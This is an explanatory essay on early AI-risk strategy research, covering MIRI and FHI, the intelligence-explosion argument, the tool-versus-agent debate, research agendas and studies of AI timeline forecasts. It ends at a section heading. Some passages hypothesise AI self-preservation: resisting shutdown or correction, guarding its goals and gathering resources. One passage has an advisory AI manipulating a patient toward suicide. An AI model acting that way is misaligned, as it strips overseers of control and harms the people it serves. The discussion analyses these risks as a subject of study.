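# Early research agendas on AI risk: stating the problem, judging how worried to be, and choosing what to do

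## The people, the period and the basic terms

Between about 2000 and 2015, a few dozen researchers tried to work out whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) threatened humanity, when it might arrive, and what people could usefully do in advance. This was strategy research, distinct from the technical work of designing safe systems. Most of the researchers worked at or around two small organisations, the Singularity Institute in California and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University. They had almost no advanced systems to study, which explains much of what looks odd about their methods.

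The worry is older than either organisation. The English novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that people were creating their own successors by improving machines. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them, at some stage, to take control. I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, proposed a mechanism in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity could design still better machines. It would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control (quoted in Burden 2023, *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*). In 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge brought the idea to a wider audience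 under the name "singularity" and counted human extinction among the possible results. Good had hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980, but most of the discussion did not happen until the 1990s, on internet mailing lists where Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom, Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg all took part.

### Two institutes and their people

Yudkowsky, who had no formal education past high school, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to Burden, its first mission was to build safe advanced AI because such a system might do enormous good. Its staff later turned to the dangers of AI that anyone might build. By 2013 it had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

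Yudkowsky wrote most of the institute's early theory. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman did much of the strategy work. In 2009, for example, Shulman wrote on "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions", and Salamon offered "a back of the envelope calculation" of how much it matters to know what matters. Luke Muehlhauser took over as executive director in 2011 and pushed the staff to publish ideas they had mostly confined to conversation and blog posts. By March 2012 the staff had more peer-reviewed publications forthcoming that year than the institute had produced in the previous eleven years.

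Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher with some training in physics and computational neuroscience, founded FHI in 2005 with money from James Martin, a donor who believed that humanity faced a make-or-break century. AI was not its main subject at first. Sandberg, one of its longest-serving researchers, writes in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that its early work was largely on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because the European Union would fund it. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on threats to humanity's survival, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book. Stuart Armstrong joined in 2011 to work on AI safety.

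Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who earlier worked on AI for Lockheed and NASA, and he was a research associate of FHI. He took the prospect of thinking machines as seriously as Yudkowsky did but expected the change to come more gradually, and in 2008 the two debated this at length on a shared blog. MIRI later collected their posts in a book, along with posts by colleagues including Shulman.

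The people working on AI risk were few enough to meet in one room with people who wanted to build general AI. At a conference on one Sunday in January 2011, Bostrom spoke on controlling a superintelligence and Yudkowsky on why a safe one is "not that simple" (Future of Humanity Institute, 2011). Between their talks, Demis Hassabis, of the newly founded company DeepMind, explained how neuroscience and machine learning might together produce general AI. The next day a smaller group spent about seven hours on roughly 125 pages of Bostrom's manuscript.

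### A small effort with little to test

The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) described the institute as the only organisation dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. This was fair if one excludes FHI, which had a wider remit, but the institute was small. Karnofsky (2011), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the staff early that year and recorded that the institute spent about $500,000 a year and had four full-time employees. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 and Salamon $36,000, and some of the younger researchers got room, board and $1,500 a month.

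Even these figures overstate the work on AI strategy. Yudkowsky was then writing two books on rationality. The institute's president, Michael Vassar, was planning a panel of experts to make sense of research on subjects such as nutrition. That left Salamon and Shulman, who were trying to get the group's ideas into academic publications, and a handful of fellows. According to the 2011 plan, the institute would have used another $500,000 a year to hire two more full-time researchers, offer prizes for solving important problems and run a two-week summer programme for mathematically gifted students.

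Funding was also insecure. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 that the institute received in the year before Karnofsky's interview. *SIAI* (2011), an outside review of the institute's tax filings, documents the same dependence on a few large donors in earlier years and a theft of $118,803 in 2009, nearly a fifth of that year's receipts. FHI was no richer. In its early years it had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and its first backer provided £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. Sandberg recalls that the researchers sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills.

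Karnofsky accepted many of the institute's most controversial premises, but he doubted that this team could do anything about the problem they described. He saw few achievements that would impress an outsider, and the people best placed to judge the institute's arguments mostly ignored them. The staff conceded that this was a reasonable view from outside. But they were wary of one remedy he suggested, producing patents and useful software, because knowledge that helps people build AI in general might hasten the outcome they feared. This caution was consistent with their beliefs, though it left outsiders with less work to check.

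Early researchers could not experiment on the machine they were worried about because it did not exist, and part of the concern was that the first one might leave no chance of a second try. Large neural networks, which learn from great numbers of examples, took off only in 2012. So the researchers mostly reasoned about an idealised agent that always picks the action it expects to serve its goal best. Burden points out that humans, the most generally intelligent creatures known, do not obviously behave like this, so a conclusion about the ideal agent needs a further argument before it applies to a real machine. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) defended using weak methods when the stakes may be extremely high, because the alternative is to ignore the problem. This seems like a good reason to do the work, but it is no reason to put much trust in the results.

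### The basic terms

Human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means a machine that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. A program that could take over the desk work of a tax lawyer, a physicist and an office manager would qualify, but a chess program would not, however well it plays.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the cleverest people in almost every area, from social skills and general wisdom to creative work in science. The definition does not specify what the intellect is made of or whether it is conscious. It excludes groups such as the scientific community, which can do many things that no single scientist can but is not an intellect. In some respects the community performs far worse than one brain; for example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with it.

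An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine ability after AI becomes good enough to improve AI. Suppose a machine matches its designers at designing AI. It builds a somewhat better designer, which builds a better one still, and so on. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about whether these rounds would speed up or run into harder and harder problems. Researchers call the period between human-level AI and superintelligence the takeoff, and describe it as "hard" or "fast" if it is short.

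Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave the field its term for the worst outcomes. An existential risk is one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons would be horrible and global, but it falls outside the definition because humanity could recover from it. One of Bostrom's examples of an existential risk is a superintelligence with badly chosen goals. Asked to solve a mathematical problem, it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. He ranked this fourth among the sudden ways for intelligent life to end, below risks including nuclear war and the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, and offered the ranking only as a basis for discussion.

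Bostrom's notion of risk is also subjective, in that whether something is a risk depends on what people know when they have to decide. He counts the first atomic test as an existential risk because some people at the time worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, even though physicists now know it could not have. This subjectivity matters for all the group's later work with probabilities.

Friendly AI was the Singularity Institute's name for AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) gave the example of an unfriendly AI built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. A superintelligence whose only goal was this would have reason to take the resources people need to live. They thought that copying present human values into the machine would not be enough. If the ancient Greeks had built such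 a machine and permanently given it their values, it would have left no room for later moral progress such as the prohibition of slavery. One proposal, which Yudkowsky set out in 2004, was to have the machine work out what people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wished to be.

Whole brain emulation (WBE), or "uploading", was one possible way to reach human-level AI. It means running a detailed copy of a particular human brain on a computer. Engineers would scan the brain of, say, a living mathematician and build a software model so faithful that it behaved essentially as she would, with her memories and skill at proofs. Sandberg and Bostrom stressed that engineers might manage this without understanding how the brain produces intelligence, but would need a complete record of its parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment.

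De novo AI is AI that people design from scratch, without copying a brain. A chess program is a simple example. Neuromorphic AI falls between de novo AI and emulation because its designers borrow some of the brain's workings but don't copy any particular person's brain. Emulation was easier to forecast than AI in general because it had a fairly well-defined goal, and one could at least list the scanners and computers it would require. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that for AI in general, there was no clear measure of how far away success was.

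### Where the period ends

Bostrom's chapter grew into a book, *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), this dense book became a Times best-seller, and Burden treats it as the culmination of the largely theoretical era. Also in 2014, Katja Grace, a researcher who worked with MIRI, helped start AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence on questions such as when human-level AI might come. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, held a conference in Puerto Rico that brought leading AI researchers together with the people who had been worrying about AI. Much more funding soon followed. The first technical agendas, which list problems that mathematicians and computer scientists could start on at once, date from about the same time. FHI closed in April 2024 after years of friction with its faculty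 at Oxford.

AI systems have changed more since 2011 than the institutions have. In 2011, computers outperformed people in narrow areas such as arithmetic and chess. The general-purpose models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading companies that build them.

Early researchers on AI risk faced three tasks. They had to state the problem precisely enough that a critic could reject a particular step in the argument and say why. They had to judge the danger, which required forecasting when human-level AI would arrive and how fast takeoff would be, and estimating the chance that it would go badly. And they had to choose what to do: which technologies to hasten or delay, how to keep governments from racing one another, and how to use very little money and very few people. As late as 2012, most of the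 known research problems were still not clearly defined, so much of the effort went into the first task.

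## Stating the problem as claims and questions

In December 2011 Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, posted part of a draft chapter on the discussion site LessWrong for readers to criticise. *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* (lukeprog, 2011) opened with the sentence "Humans may create human-level artificial intelligence in this century." One reader objected that this "says so little" and asked him to define AI where he first used the term. The complaint was fair, since almost anything may happen in a century, and so nobody could disagree with the sentence or learn much from it.

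The finished chapter, which he and Salamon published in 2012 as *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, contains something better. They defended three claims:

1. There is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100.
2. If they do, there is a good chance that an intelligence explosion will follow and lead to vastly superhuman AI.
3. An intelligence explosion that nobody controls could wipe out everything humans value, and one that people do control would do them enormous good.

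A critic can dispute these claims one at a time. Someone who doubts that human-level AI will come this century can still accept that an intelligence explosion would follow if it did. Salamon and Bostrom (2011) had already tried to separate the assumptions that would make an explosion plausible from the evidence for them in *The Intelligence Explosion*. The words "substantial" and "good" are still vague, but a reader can at least ask how large a chance the writers have in mind.

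### The support for each claim

Muehlhauser and Salamon had no reliable forecasting method for defending the claim about 2100. They listed what would speed progress up, such as cheaper computing, larger datasets and a better understanding of the brain, and what would slow it down, such as chips that stopped improving or a collapse of civilisation. There was also more than one route to AI, since de novo AI might still work if brain emulation proved impossible. None of this yields a date, but people still have to guess, because a donor who refuses to fund safety research on the grounds that nobody knows when AI will come is acting as if it were far off.

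Muehlhauser and Salamon added to Good's argument for an intelligence explosion by giving reasons to think that human-level AI would not stay at that level. Electronic signals can travel at a large fraction of the speed of light, while nerve signals travel at about a hundred metres a second at most. A human expert takes decades to train, but anyone with enough hardware can copy a trained program quickly. Programmers, or the program itself, can also edit its code, which nobody can do to a brain. So if a machine became as good at AI research as one competent human, its owners might soon have the equivalent of thousands of such researchers, all working fast, though this doesn't settle how quickly they would get results.

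Two arguments support the claim that the outcome could be ruinous. In the first, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that machines with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones. For example, a robot whose only goal is to win chess games can't win any if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It would win fewer games if somebody gave it a different goal, so it also has a reason to protect the goal it has. More computing power would let it search more moves, and copies of itself could play more games. Omohundro's list of these instrumental goals included self-protection, acquiring resources, replication, preserving one's goals, efficiency and self-improvement. The robot would have reasons to pursue them even without malice or feelings, as long as it chose its actions by how much they contribute to winning.

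The other argument, made by Yudkowsky, is that human values are complex, so no short rule captures them and leaving something out can be as bad as getting something wrong. In one of his examples, a machine gets every human value right except the dislike of boredom, and it fills the future with a single excellent experience repeated forever. The two arguments are much stronger together, because most goals a programmer might write down would omit something important, and a powerful machine pursuing almost any of them would have reason to gather resources and resist correction.

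The positive half of the claim got less attention. An AI that shared human values could presumably use the same abilities to cure diseases and end poverty. This is easy to accept if we assume people could control such a machine, but Muehlhauser and Salamon argued only that control would be worth having and did not show that anyone could achieve it.

### Why they told no stories

Muehlhauser and Salamon refused to tell detailed stories about the future, which may frustrate a reader who wants the chapter to explain how a program on a server could come to threaten anybody. They refused because each step added to a story makes it less probable, even if every step is plausible. If a story has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of happening, given the ones before, the chance of the whole story is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. Psychologists had found that people often judge a detailed scenario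 more likely than a more general one that includes it.

So they argued instead for outcomes that could come about in many different ways, as eyes evolved separately in many kinds of animal. If there are ten independent routes to an outcome and each has only a 10% chance of leading there, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. This figure depends on the routes being independent. If the same obstacle would block all ten, the chance may be not much more than 10%.

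Leaving out the details also had a drawback, since it is hard to defend against a danger that nobody has described. By 2014 Muehlhauser wanted some of the detail back. In *Project guide*, Grace and Muehlhauser suggested that somebody compile a list of concrete ways an AI might gain influence over world affairs. They thought the list would show which routes people could close off through surveillance or better security, and that people would take the risk more seriously if they could picture it. Whoever made the list was to check that none of the ideas was dangerous to publish. Such a list was consistent with the earlier refusal, because it implies only that some of the routes are open.

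### Premises that the three claims leave out

By 2012 Karnofsky doubted the Singularity Institute's argument as well as its staff. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) tried to write out the argument for himself. In his version, somebody builds a machine vastly more intelligent than humans within 20 to 100 years. The machine probably has a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, and it acts to get the highest score it can. It is too powerful for people to stop. Humans value only a tiny subset of what is possible, so the machine will essentially wipe humanity out unless its designers take great care over the function. The crucial task is therefore to develop a theory of how to write a safe utility function.

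The argument laid out this way has steps that are missing from the three claims, none of which involves utility functions. Karnofsky thought the whole scenario was far more specific than it looked. This is awkward for people who avoided stories because they are improbable, since unstated steps lower the joint probability just as much as stated ones.

He gave examples of how the future might depart from the scenario. Specialised programs might change the world so much before general AI arrived that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before anybody was using the internet. Intelligence and friendliness might also turn out to be hard to separate in practice. The makers of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could judge how intelligent it was only by how helpful it was. This second suggestion has held up fairly well, since companies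 now train chatbots to be capable and to do what users mean at the same time. But the worry remains, because a machine can understand what people want without being disposed to do it.

Karnofsky also questioned whether a powerful AI that cared nothing for humans would attack them. He compared this to how humans treat mosquitoes. Humans are far more intelligent than mosquitoes, do not value their welfare and would like to eradicate them in many places, yet have not done so. If mosquitoes could negotiate honestly, people might well prefer a deal. The analogy weakens the step from indifference to extermination, but it does not rule out unintended harm, since humans have driven many species extinct without meaning to.

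"Human-level" is also less clear than it seems. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, rejects the idea that machine intelligence lies on a single scale. On this view, a system can have outstanding general intelligence and still make errors that look stupid, and an excellent IQ test score does not justify conclusions about its other abilities. If this is right, there may be no particular day on which machines reach the human level. The definition of HLMI avoids some of this problem by covering virtually all cognitive tasks, but it is so demanding that AI could transform the world before meeting it.

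A more recent version of the argument needs fewer of the doubtful steps. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI that can accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. The resulting dangers include new weapons of mass destruction and autocracies that rely on AI. In this version, an intelligence explosion could be disastrous even if engineers kept every machine under control, because the people controlling the machines might misuse them.

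### Could AI be a tool?

The missing premise that caused the most argument was that an advanced AI would be an agent. Omohundro had built this into his definition of AI as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps, which scores many possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who doesn't like the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no goal that tricking her would serve.

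Karnofsky distinguished between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool reports it, along with its likely consequences and other options that scored well. Programmers can choose the reporting version as long as they can separate the calculation from what comes after it. Karnofsky thought this should be the default picture of general AI because nearly all existing software could run that way, and he accused the institute of encouraging people to build agents, the more dangerous kind of system. A general-purpose tool could even help work out how to build a safe agent, and people could test its suggestions before relying on them.

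*Tools versus agents*, one of the replies on LessWrong, uses an example to show the appeal of tool AI. Somebody asks an AI to prevent human suffering, and it comes up with two plans: kill all humans, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent might carry out the first plan, whereas a tool would only list both, and any sane person would pick the second.

Karnofsky expected three replies. The first was that general AI would come from a program rewriting itself, which would inevitably produce an agent. He answered that the process could stop after a set number of rounds and yield a better tool. The second was that a tool would have to gather data in order to score its options. He answered that it could treat its data as fixed and, where more would help, explain to its users what to collect and why. The third was that people competing for power might build agents anyway.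 Karnofsky granted this but thought that anyone so reckless was unlikely to stop and apply a theory of Friendliness, so the world would need security measures to prevent them from launching an agent.

Yudkowsky replied at length the same year, arguing mainly that "show the user a plan" sounds simple in English but is not simple to build. A machine cannot score every possible action, even in tiny worlds. Mathematicians and programmers took about thirty years to establish that any position of a Rubik's Cube can be solved in twenty moves, and they still had no practical way to find the shortest solution to each one. A machine planning in the real world would have to use shortcuts, so its suggestions would depend on those shortcuts as well as on the user's request.

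A machine that recommends plans would also have to explain them. Suppose it recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. Biologists may be unable to check this, so the user would still have to take the plan on trust. Instructing the machine to prefer plans that people understand creates new problems, because it would then choose what to tell people partly by how it affects them. A reader of Karnofsky's post gave the example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine predicts that the patient will die soon, and the patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

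Yudkowsky also denied that tools were the natural form of software. Computers reallocate memory without asking permission, and trading programs buy and sell shares in microseconds. He argued that people notice the programs that consult them and forget the rest. Other critics argued that agents would be more useful commercially, just as a taxi is more useful than directions to the airport. Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute who had debated Karnofsky in 2011, had asked whether extending a tool into a general agent would be trivial.

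Karnofsky was not persuaded that the explanations would be so hard. Programmers had repeatedly built displays that let people see why a program recommended something. Yudkowsky responded by citing the program that won a million-dollar competition to predict which films Netflix customers would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and nobody could easily say why it made a given prediction.

By late 2026, AI agents are in everyday use, and neither side of the dispute has proved entirely right. Karnofsky was right that general-purpose AI could first reach the public as something that answered questions, and that people would be able to experiment with it before giving it much freedom. Its makers also did not write down a utility function for it. But the separation between advising and acting gave little protection. To turn a language model into an agent, a developer writes a program that carries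 out each command the model produces, returns the result to the model and prompts it for the next command. Developers did this as soon as the models were good enough, mostly because agents save people work. Tallinn's question was a very good one, because whether a system is a tool depends on how it is used, and the user can change that.

Yudkowsky was right about opacity too, since the inner workings of large neural networks are much harder to follow than a route planner's. The spread of agents shows that people will not stick to tools when agents are more useful. It doesn't show that tools would have been no safer, or that Omohundro's argument fully applies to today's agents. He reasoned about machines that consistently maximise something, and today's agents do so only roughly, if at all.

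Researchers also kept looking for alternatives to the single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected that studies of superintelligence typically treated AI as the mind of a rational agent, an abstraction first developed as an idealised model of human decision makers. He proposed thinking of general intelligence as a comprehensive set of AI services. This was a fuller answer than Karnofsky's, because services can include acting on limited tasks.

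### From claims to questions

Karnofsky's most damaging criticism was that the institute's arguments were too vague to rebut. Muehlhauser agreed that the institute had not addressed some of these points clearly in writing, and he had already begun to break the subject into smaller problems. In a 2011 list, he divided them into safe architectures, safe goals and strategy. One architectural problem was how a machine could keep its goal when its understanding of the world changed. For example, what should a machine do if its goal refers to caloric, the fluid that eighteenth-century chemists thought heat consisted of, and it learns that no such fluid exists? One problem about goals was how to extract a consistent set of values from people whose choices contradict one another. Strategy included predicting technology and dealing with governments.

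Muehlhauser warned that defining each problem was part of the problem, and that he had probably stated all of them poorly. Poor wording was a bigger handicap for the strategy problems than for the others. A proof will settle a mathematical problem that is stated well enough, but it's not obvious what would settle the question of how to deal with governments.

In April 2012 he published a longer list of strategic questions in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. There were 25, some of them from a workshop the previous year whose participants had also wondered about doing the research on a seastead, a floating settlement at sea. Sorted by the kind of answer they call for, they look like this:

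| Kind of question | Questions, with their original numbers |
|---|---|
| Forecasting | How to predict technology (1); economic models of emulations and self-improving systems (12); how much neuroscience will help AI (15); how hard a takeoff will be (20) |
| Danger | AI compared with other existential risks (10); the difficulty of Friendly AI (14); whether uploading can avoid leading to neuromorphic AI (16); whether any question-answering "Oracle AI" is safe and feasible (22); hazards from computations themselves, such as self-fulfilling prophecies (23) |
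| Intervention | Which technologies to encourage (2); what is safe to discuss (3); preventing an arms race (4); making people more rational (5); attracting money and support (6); which interventions to prioritise (7); dealing with governments and companies (8); where donors should give (9); which problems to leave to an AI (11); ensuring that a Friendly AI team is altruistic (13); how much it should spend on security (17); recruiting talent (18); stabilising the world to gain time (19); strategy versus direct work (21) |
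| Method | How to get better at answering strategic questions (24); how other fields answer theirs (25) |

Fourteen of the 25 questions are about what to do, and only nine are about what will happen or how bad it would be. This is natural for people in a hurry, but the answers to many of the fourteen depend on the answers to the nine. Whether to spend money on recruiting or on preventing an arms race, for example, depends partly on how long there is before human-level AI. The questions also overlap a lot, since knowing which interventions to prioritise would tell donors most of what they need.

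The list has several faults to look for in any research agenda. Some terms lack usable definitions. Question 5 is about raising the "sanity waterline", roughly how rational people are in general, but Muehlhauser gave no way to measure it. He did not rank the questions, so comparing AI with all other existential risks has the same priority as setting a security budget. He did ask readers which three to five would be easiest to make progress on, but he assigned none of them to anyone. The worst fault is that there is often no way to tell when somebody has answered a question. "How hard is it to create Friendly AI?" could be answered with a number of years, a probability of success or a list of unsolved problems, so people could argue about it indefinitely without noticing that they were answering different questions.

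### Making a question answerable

In 2014 Muehlhauser produced another list, this time of possible studies. He and his colleagues expanded some of the entries into short guides that covered who should do the work, how it would help, what steps to follow, whom to consult and which journals might publish it. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online group reading Bostrom's book, offered research projects partly inspired by the list.

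Question 2 on the 2012 list, about which technologies to encourage, can show how to turn a vague question into an answerable one. One candidate was technology for making people more intelligent, for instance by selecting embryos. Nobody can say whether this would help without knowing what counts as helping. A better question is whether more intelligent people would speed up progress toward safe AI more than progress toward dangerous AI. This version makes a comparison, but the people it concerns do not exist yet.

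House and Muehlhauser, in *Project guide*, got around this by asking what safe AI might require besides raw intelligence. They suggested metacognition, the ability to monitor and correct one's own thinking, and success at philosophy. One can then ask whether existing people with extremely high IQs have more of both than people with merely high IQs. For metacognition, they turned to the psychologist Keith Stanovich, who distinguishes the mind's processing power from its tendency to reflect on what it is doing. His theory predicts that a high IQ will help with some tests of reasoning but not others.

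In a well-known test problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Many clever people say ten cents before they check, but the answer is five. So the question might finally become how much scores on a specified set of such problems rise with IQ among adults with IQs above 130. A psychologist could recruit volunteers and find out, ideally after writing down how small a rise would count against intelligence enhancement. House and Muehlhauser noted that a psychology journal might publish the result without any mention of AI.

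A pattern among people alive today might not hold for people whose parents had selected them as embryos, and solving puzzles about bats and balls is very different from designing a safe machine. The philosophical half of the project has a more serious problem, because researchers must decide which philosophical views are correct before they can measure success at philosophy. House and Muehlhauser tentatively suggested counting atheism as correct, a view that 72.8% of respondents to a survey of philosophers accepted or leaned towards. A study like that could measure agreement with philosophers precisely and still tell us little about who is good at philosophy.

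Some topics are harder than others to turn into specific research questions. AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects* came out of a January 2015 workshop on "multipolar" futures, in which many parties have powerful AI and no singleton emerges. The organisers marked a project "concrete" if it was relatively likely to have specific questions and a feasible method. They marked 11 of the 31 projects concrete, along with parts of a twelfth. Seven of the nine projects on how a multipolar world might arise were concrete, but only one of the 13 on what would happen in such a world was.

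A researcher studying how such a world might arise can look at how far ahead the leading team in a software market usually is, or how often the lead changes hands. There is nothing comparable to count when studying the future of democracy in a world where anyone can cheaply create new agents, and perhaps new voters, though that may be the more important question. An agenda that kept only the concrete projects would have been easier to carry out, but it would have left out much of what worried the researchers.

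Like the 2012 list, this one was unranked. Later writers have tried to fix more of the faults. *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* explains how progress on each question could change what key decision-makers do, and gives an example or two of how to start. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* ranks its projects roughly by how excited the organisation is about them. The first is to set up an independent body to test AI systems for character traits, such as refusing requests appropriately. Forethought is already working on evaluations of this kind.

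## Judging published predictions of when AI will arrive

The first of Muehlhauser's 25 questions was how to predict technological development. In *AI Risk & Opportunity* he suggested looking through old predictions to see whether some kinds of people or circumstances tended to produce accurate ones. The Singularity Institute commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI, and they found 257, going back to the 1950s.

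Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used this collection to judge how much to trust predicted dates for human-level AI. They found no evidence that experts' predictions were better than anyone else's. This conclusion came partly from misreading a spreadsheet column, but most of their reasons for doubting such predictions do not depend on the error.

### Kinds of prediction and ways of making them

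Armstrong and Sotala counted as a prediction anything that ought to change what people expect of the future, which covers much more than dates. They sorted predictions about AI into four types:

- Timelines and outcomes say what will happen and when. In 2011, for example, John Storrs Hall predicted that AIs would be replacing scientists within a decade.
- Scenarios say what will follow if certain conditions hold. Hanson argued in 1994 that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it was cheap to run and easy to copy.
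- Plans say that a particular method, such as whole brain emulation, will work if somebody tries it.
- Issues and metastatements are about obstacles or about the whole field. The physicist David Deutsch held that nobody could build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of knowledge.

They also distinguished six ways of making a prediction. A causal model works out the result from the forces that produce it, as a physicist does with momentum and energy. A non-causal model extends a trend without explaining it. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Someone taking the outside view puts AI in a class of similar cases and expects it to behave like the rest. Other people rely on philosophical arguments, on the authority of experts, or on that of non-experts, such as famous physicists and chief executives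 speaking outside their field.

### Taking a prediction apart

The procedure starts by extracting a claim that somebody could check. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that AI was impossible because any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has a true sentence it cannot prove, while humans can supposedly see that such sentences are true. Armstrong and Sotala replaced his conclusion with the weaker, checkable claim that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI and programmers will have to deal with them. This claim is more likely to be true, but it rules out far fewer futures, which is a common result of making a prediction checkable.

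The next step is to look for hidden assumptions. Lucas assumed that a real program running on a machine is more like a logically perfect formal system than like a person, who functions despite holding inconsistent beliefs. Identifying this assumption lets someone who rejects his conclusion say exactly where they disagree with him.

Trends are harder to examine because they have no visible premises. Armstrong and Sotala proposed imagining that history had gone slightly differently, changing only things that the model ignores, and asking whether the model would still have held. Moore's law did well on this test because it seemed to need little more than a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes. Hanson's model, which uses the timing of past economic revolutions to suggest that another is due, did worse. If the industrial revolution could easily have come two centuries later, the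 dates in his series are partly accidents, and extending the series is little evidence of when the next revolution will come. This doesn't refute the model, but anyone defending it has to hold that the dates were more or less inevitable.

What remains after these steps usually rests on judgement, so the last step is to ask whether the task is one that experts do well. Psychologists had found that experts judge best when they face similar cases repeatedly, learn quickly whether they were right, can break the problem into parts and agree on what they are looking at. MIRI gave the example of astronomers, who can predict eclipses centuries ahead. People who forecast the arrival of human-level AI have almost none of these advantages. They are predicting a one-time event, and most of them will get no feedback until it happens. Building models or making interim predictions can help, but surprisingly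 few forecasters did either. Some simply reported a feeling, and Armstrong and Sotala's examples include an unpublished paper that Armstrong wrote in 2007.

How well anyone can predict AI's arrival also depends on whether it needs hard work or new ideas, which Armstrong and Sotala called grind and insight. Managers can estimate fairly well how long grind will take, at least on projects they aren't part of. Even video games, which involve a lot of creative work, usually come out not absurdly far from the planned date. Nobody can estimate how long insight will take. Armstrong and Sotala's example was the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. They thought its age hinted that a proof was probably not imminent. Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's language model Claude proved it fourteen years later, in November 2026.

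Many predictors had argued that AI would arrive when computers matched the brain in operations per second. This pure grind argument works only if no new ideas are necessary, which these predictors often didn't try to show. Armstrong and Sotala thought the forecasts for whole brain emulation were among the few that tried to.

### What the database contains

Only 95 of the 257 predictions included a usable date for human-level AI, and the dates came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. For a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down, so "between 2010 and 2041" would become 2025. If someone named a year by which AI had a 50% chance of arriving, he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median expert's prediction. He did not adjust the date when a prediction was about AI slightly below or above human level, because the two kinds were about equally common.

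Phrases like "within thirty years" required judgement because they could mean a range or an end date. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later re-analysis, points out that this method could date "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing. For each statement, AI Impacts instead recorded the earliest year by which it implied AI was more likely than not to have arrived, and the latest year by which it implied the opposite. AI Impacts also removed duplicates, survey results and some entries that were not about general AI, and added a few predictions, leaving 65. The median dates were 2037 and 2033 on its two measures, against 2030 on Armstrong's, so the choice of method made only a modest difference to the typical date.

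Experts' predictions often differed by fifty years, and seven of the 95 predictions were for after 2100. If one person predicts 2030 and another predicts 2080, at least one of them will be wrong by 25 years or more.

Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular explanations for why people predict AI badly. The first, the Maes-Garreau law, seems to be wrong. Named by the magazine editor Kevin Kelly, it is the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the law were true, older people should also predict much shorter waits than younger ones, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and predicted wait (−0.017).

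According to an old joke, AI is always about twenty years away, which is near enough to matter and too far for anyone to catch the predictor out. There is some support for this. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 others, so more than a third of all the predictions fell in a ten-year window. This cluster isn't necessarily a sign of bias, since honest forecasts also have to be most common at some distance. A cluster that stayed twenty years ahead as the decades passed would be suspicious, but the data are poor evidence for this because people made most of the predictions within about twenty years of one another.

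Armstrong and Sotala also thought it damning that 15 predictions which had already failed looked so much like the rest. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only predictions of a fairly short wait could have failed by 2012. A prediction made in 1970 that AI would take a century, for example, could not yet have failed.

### The misread column

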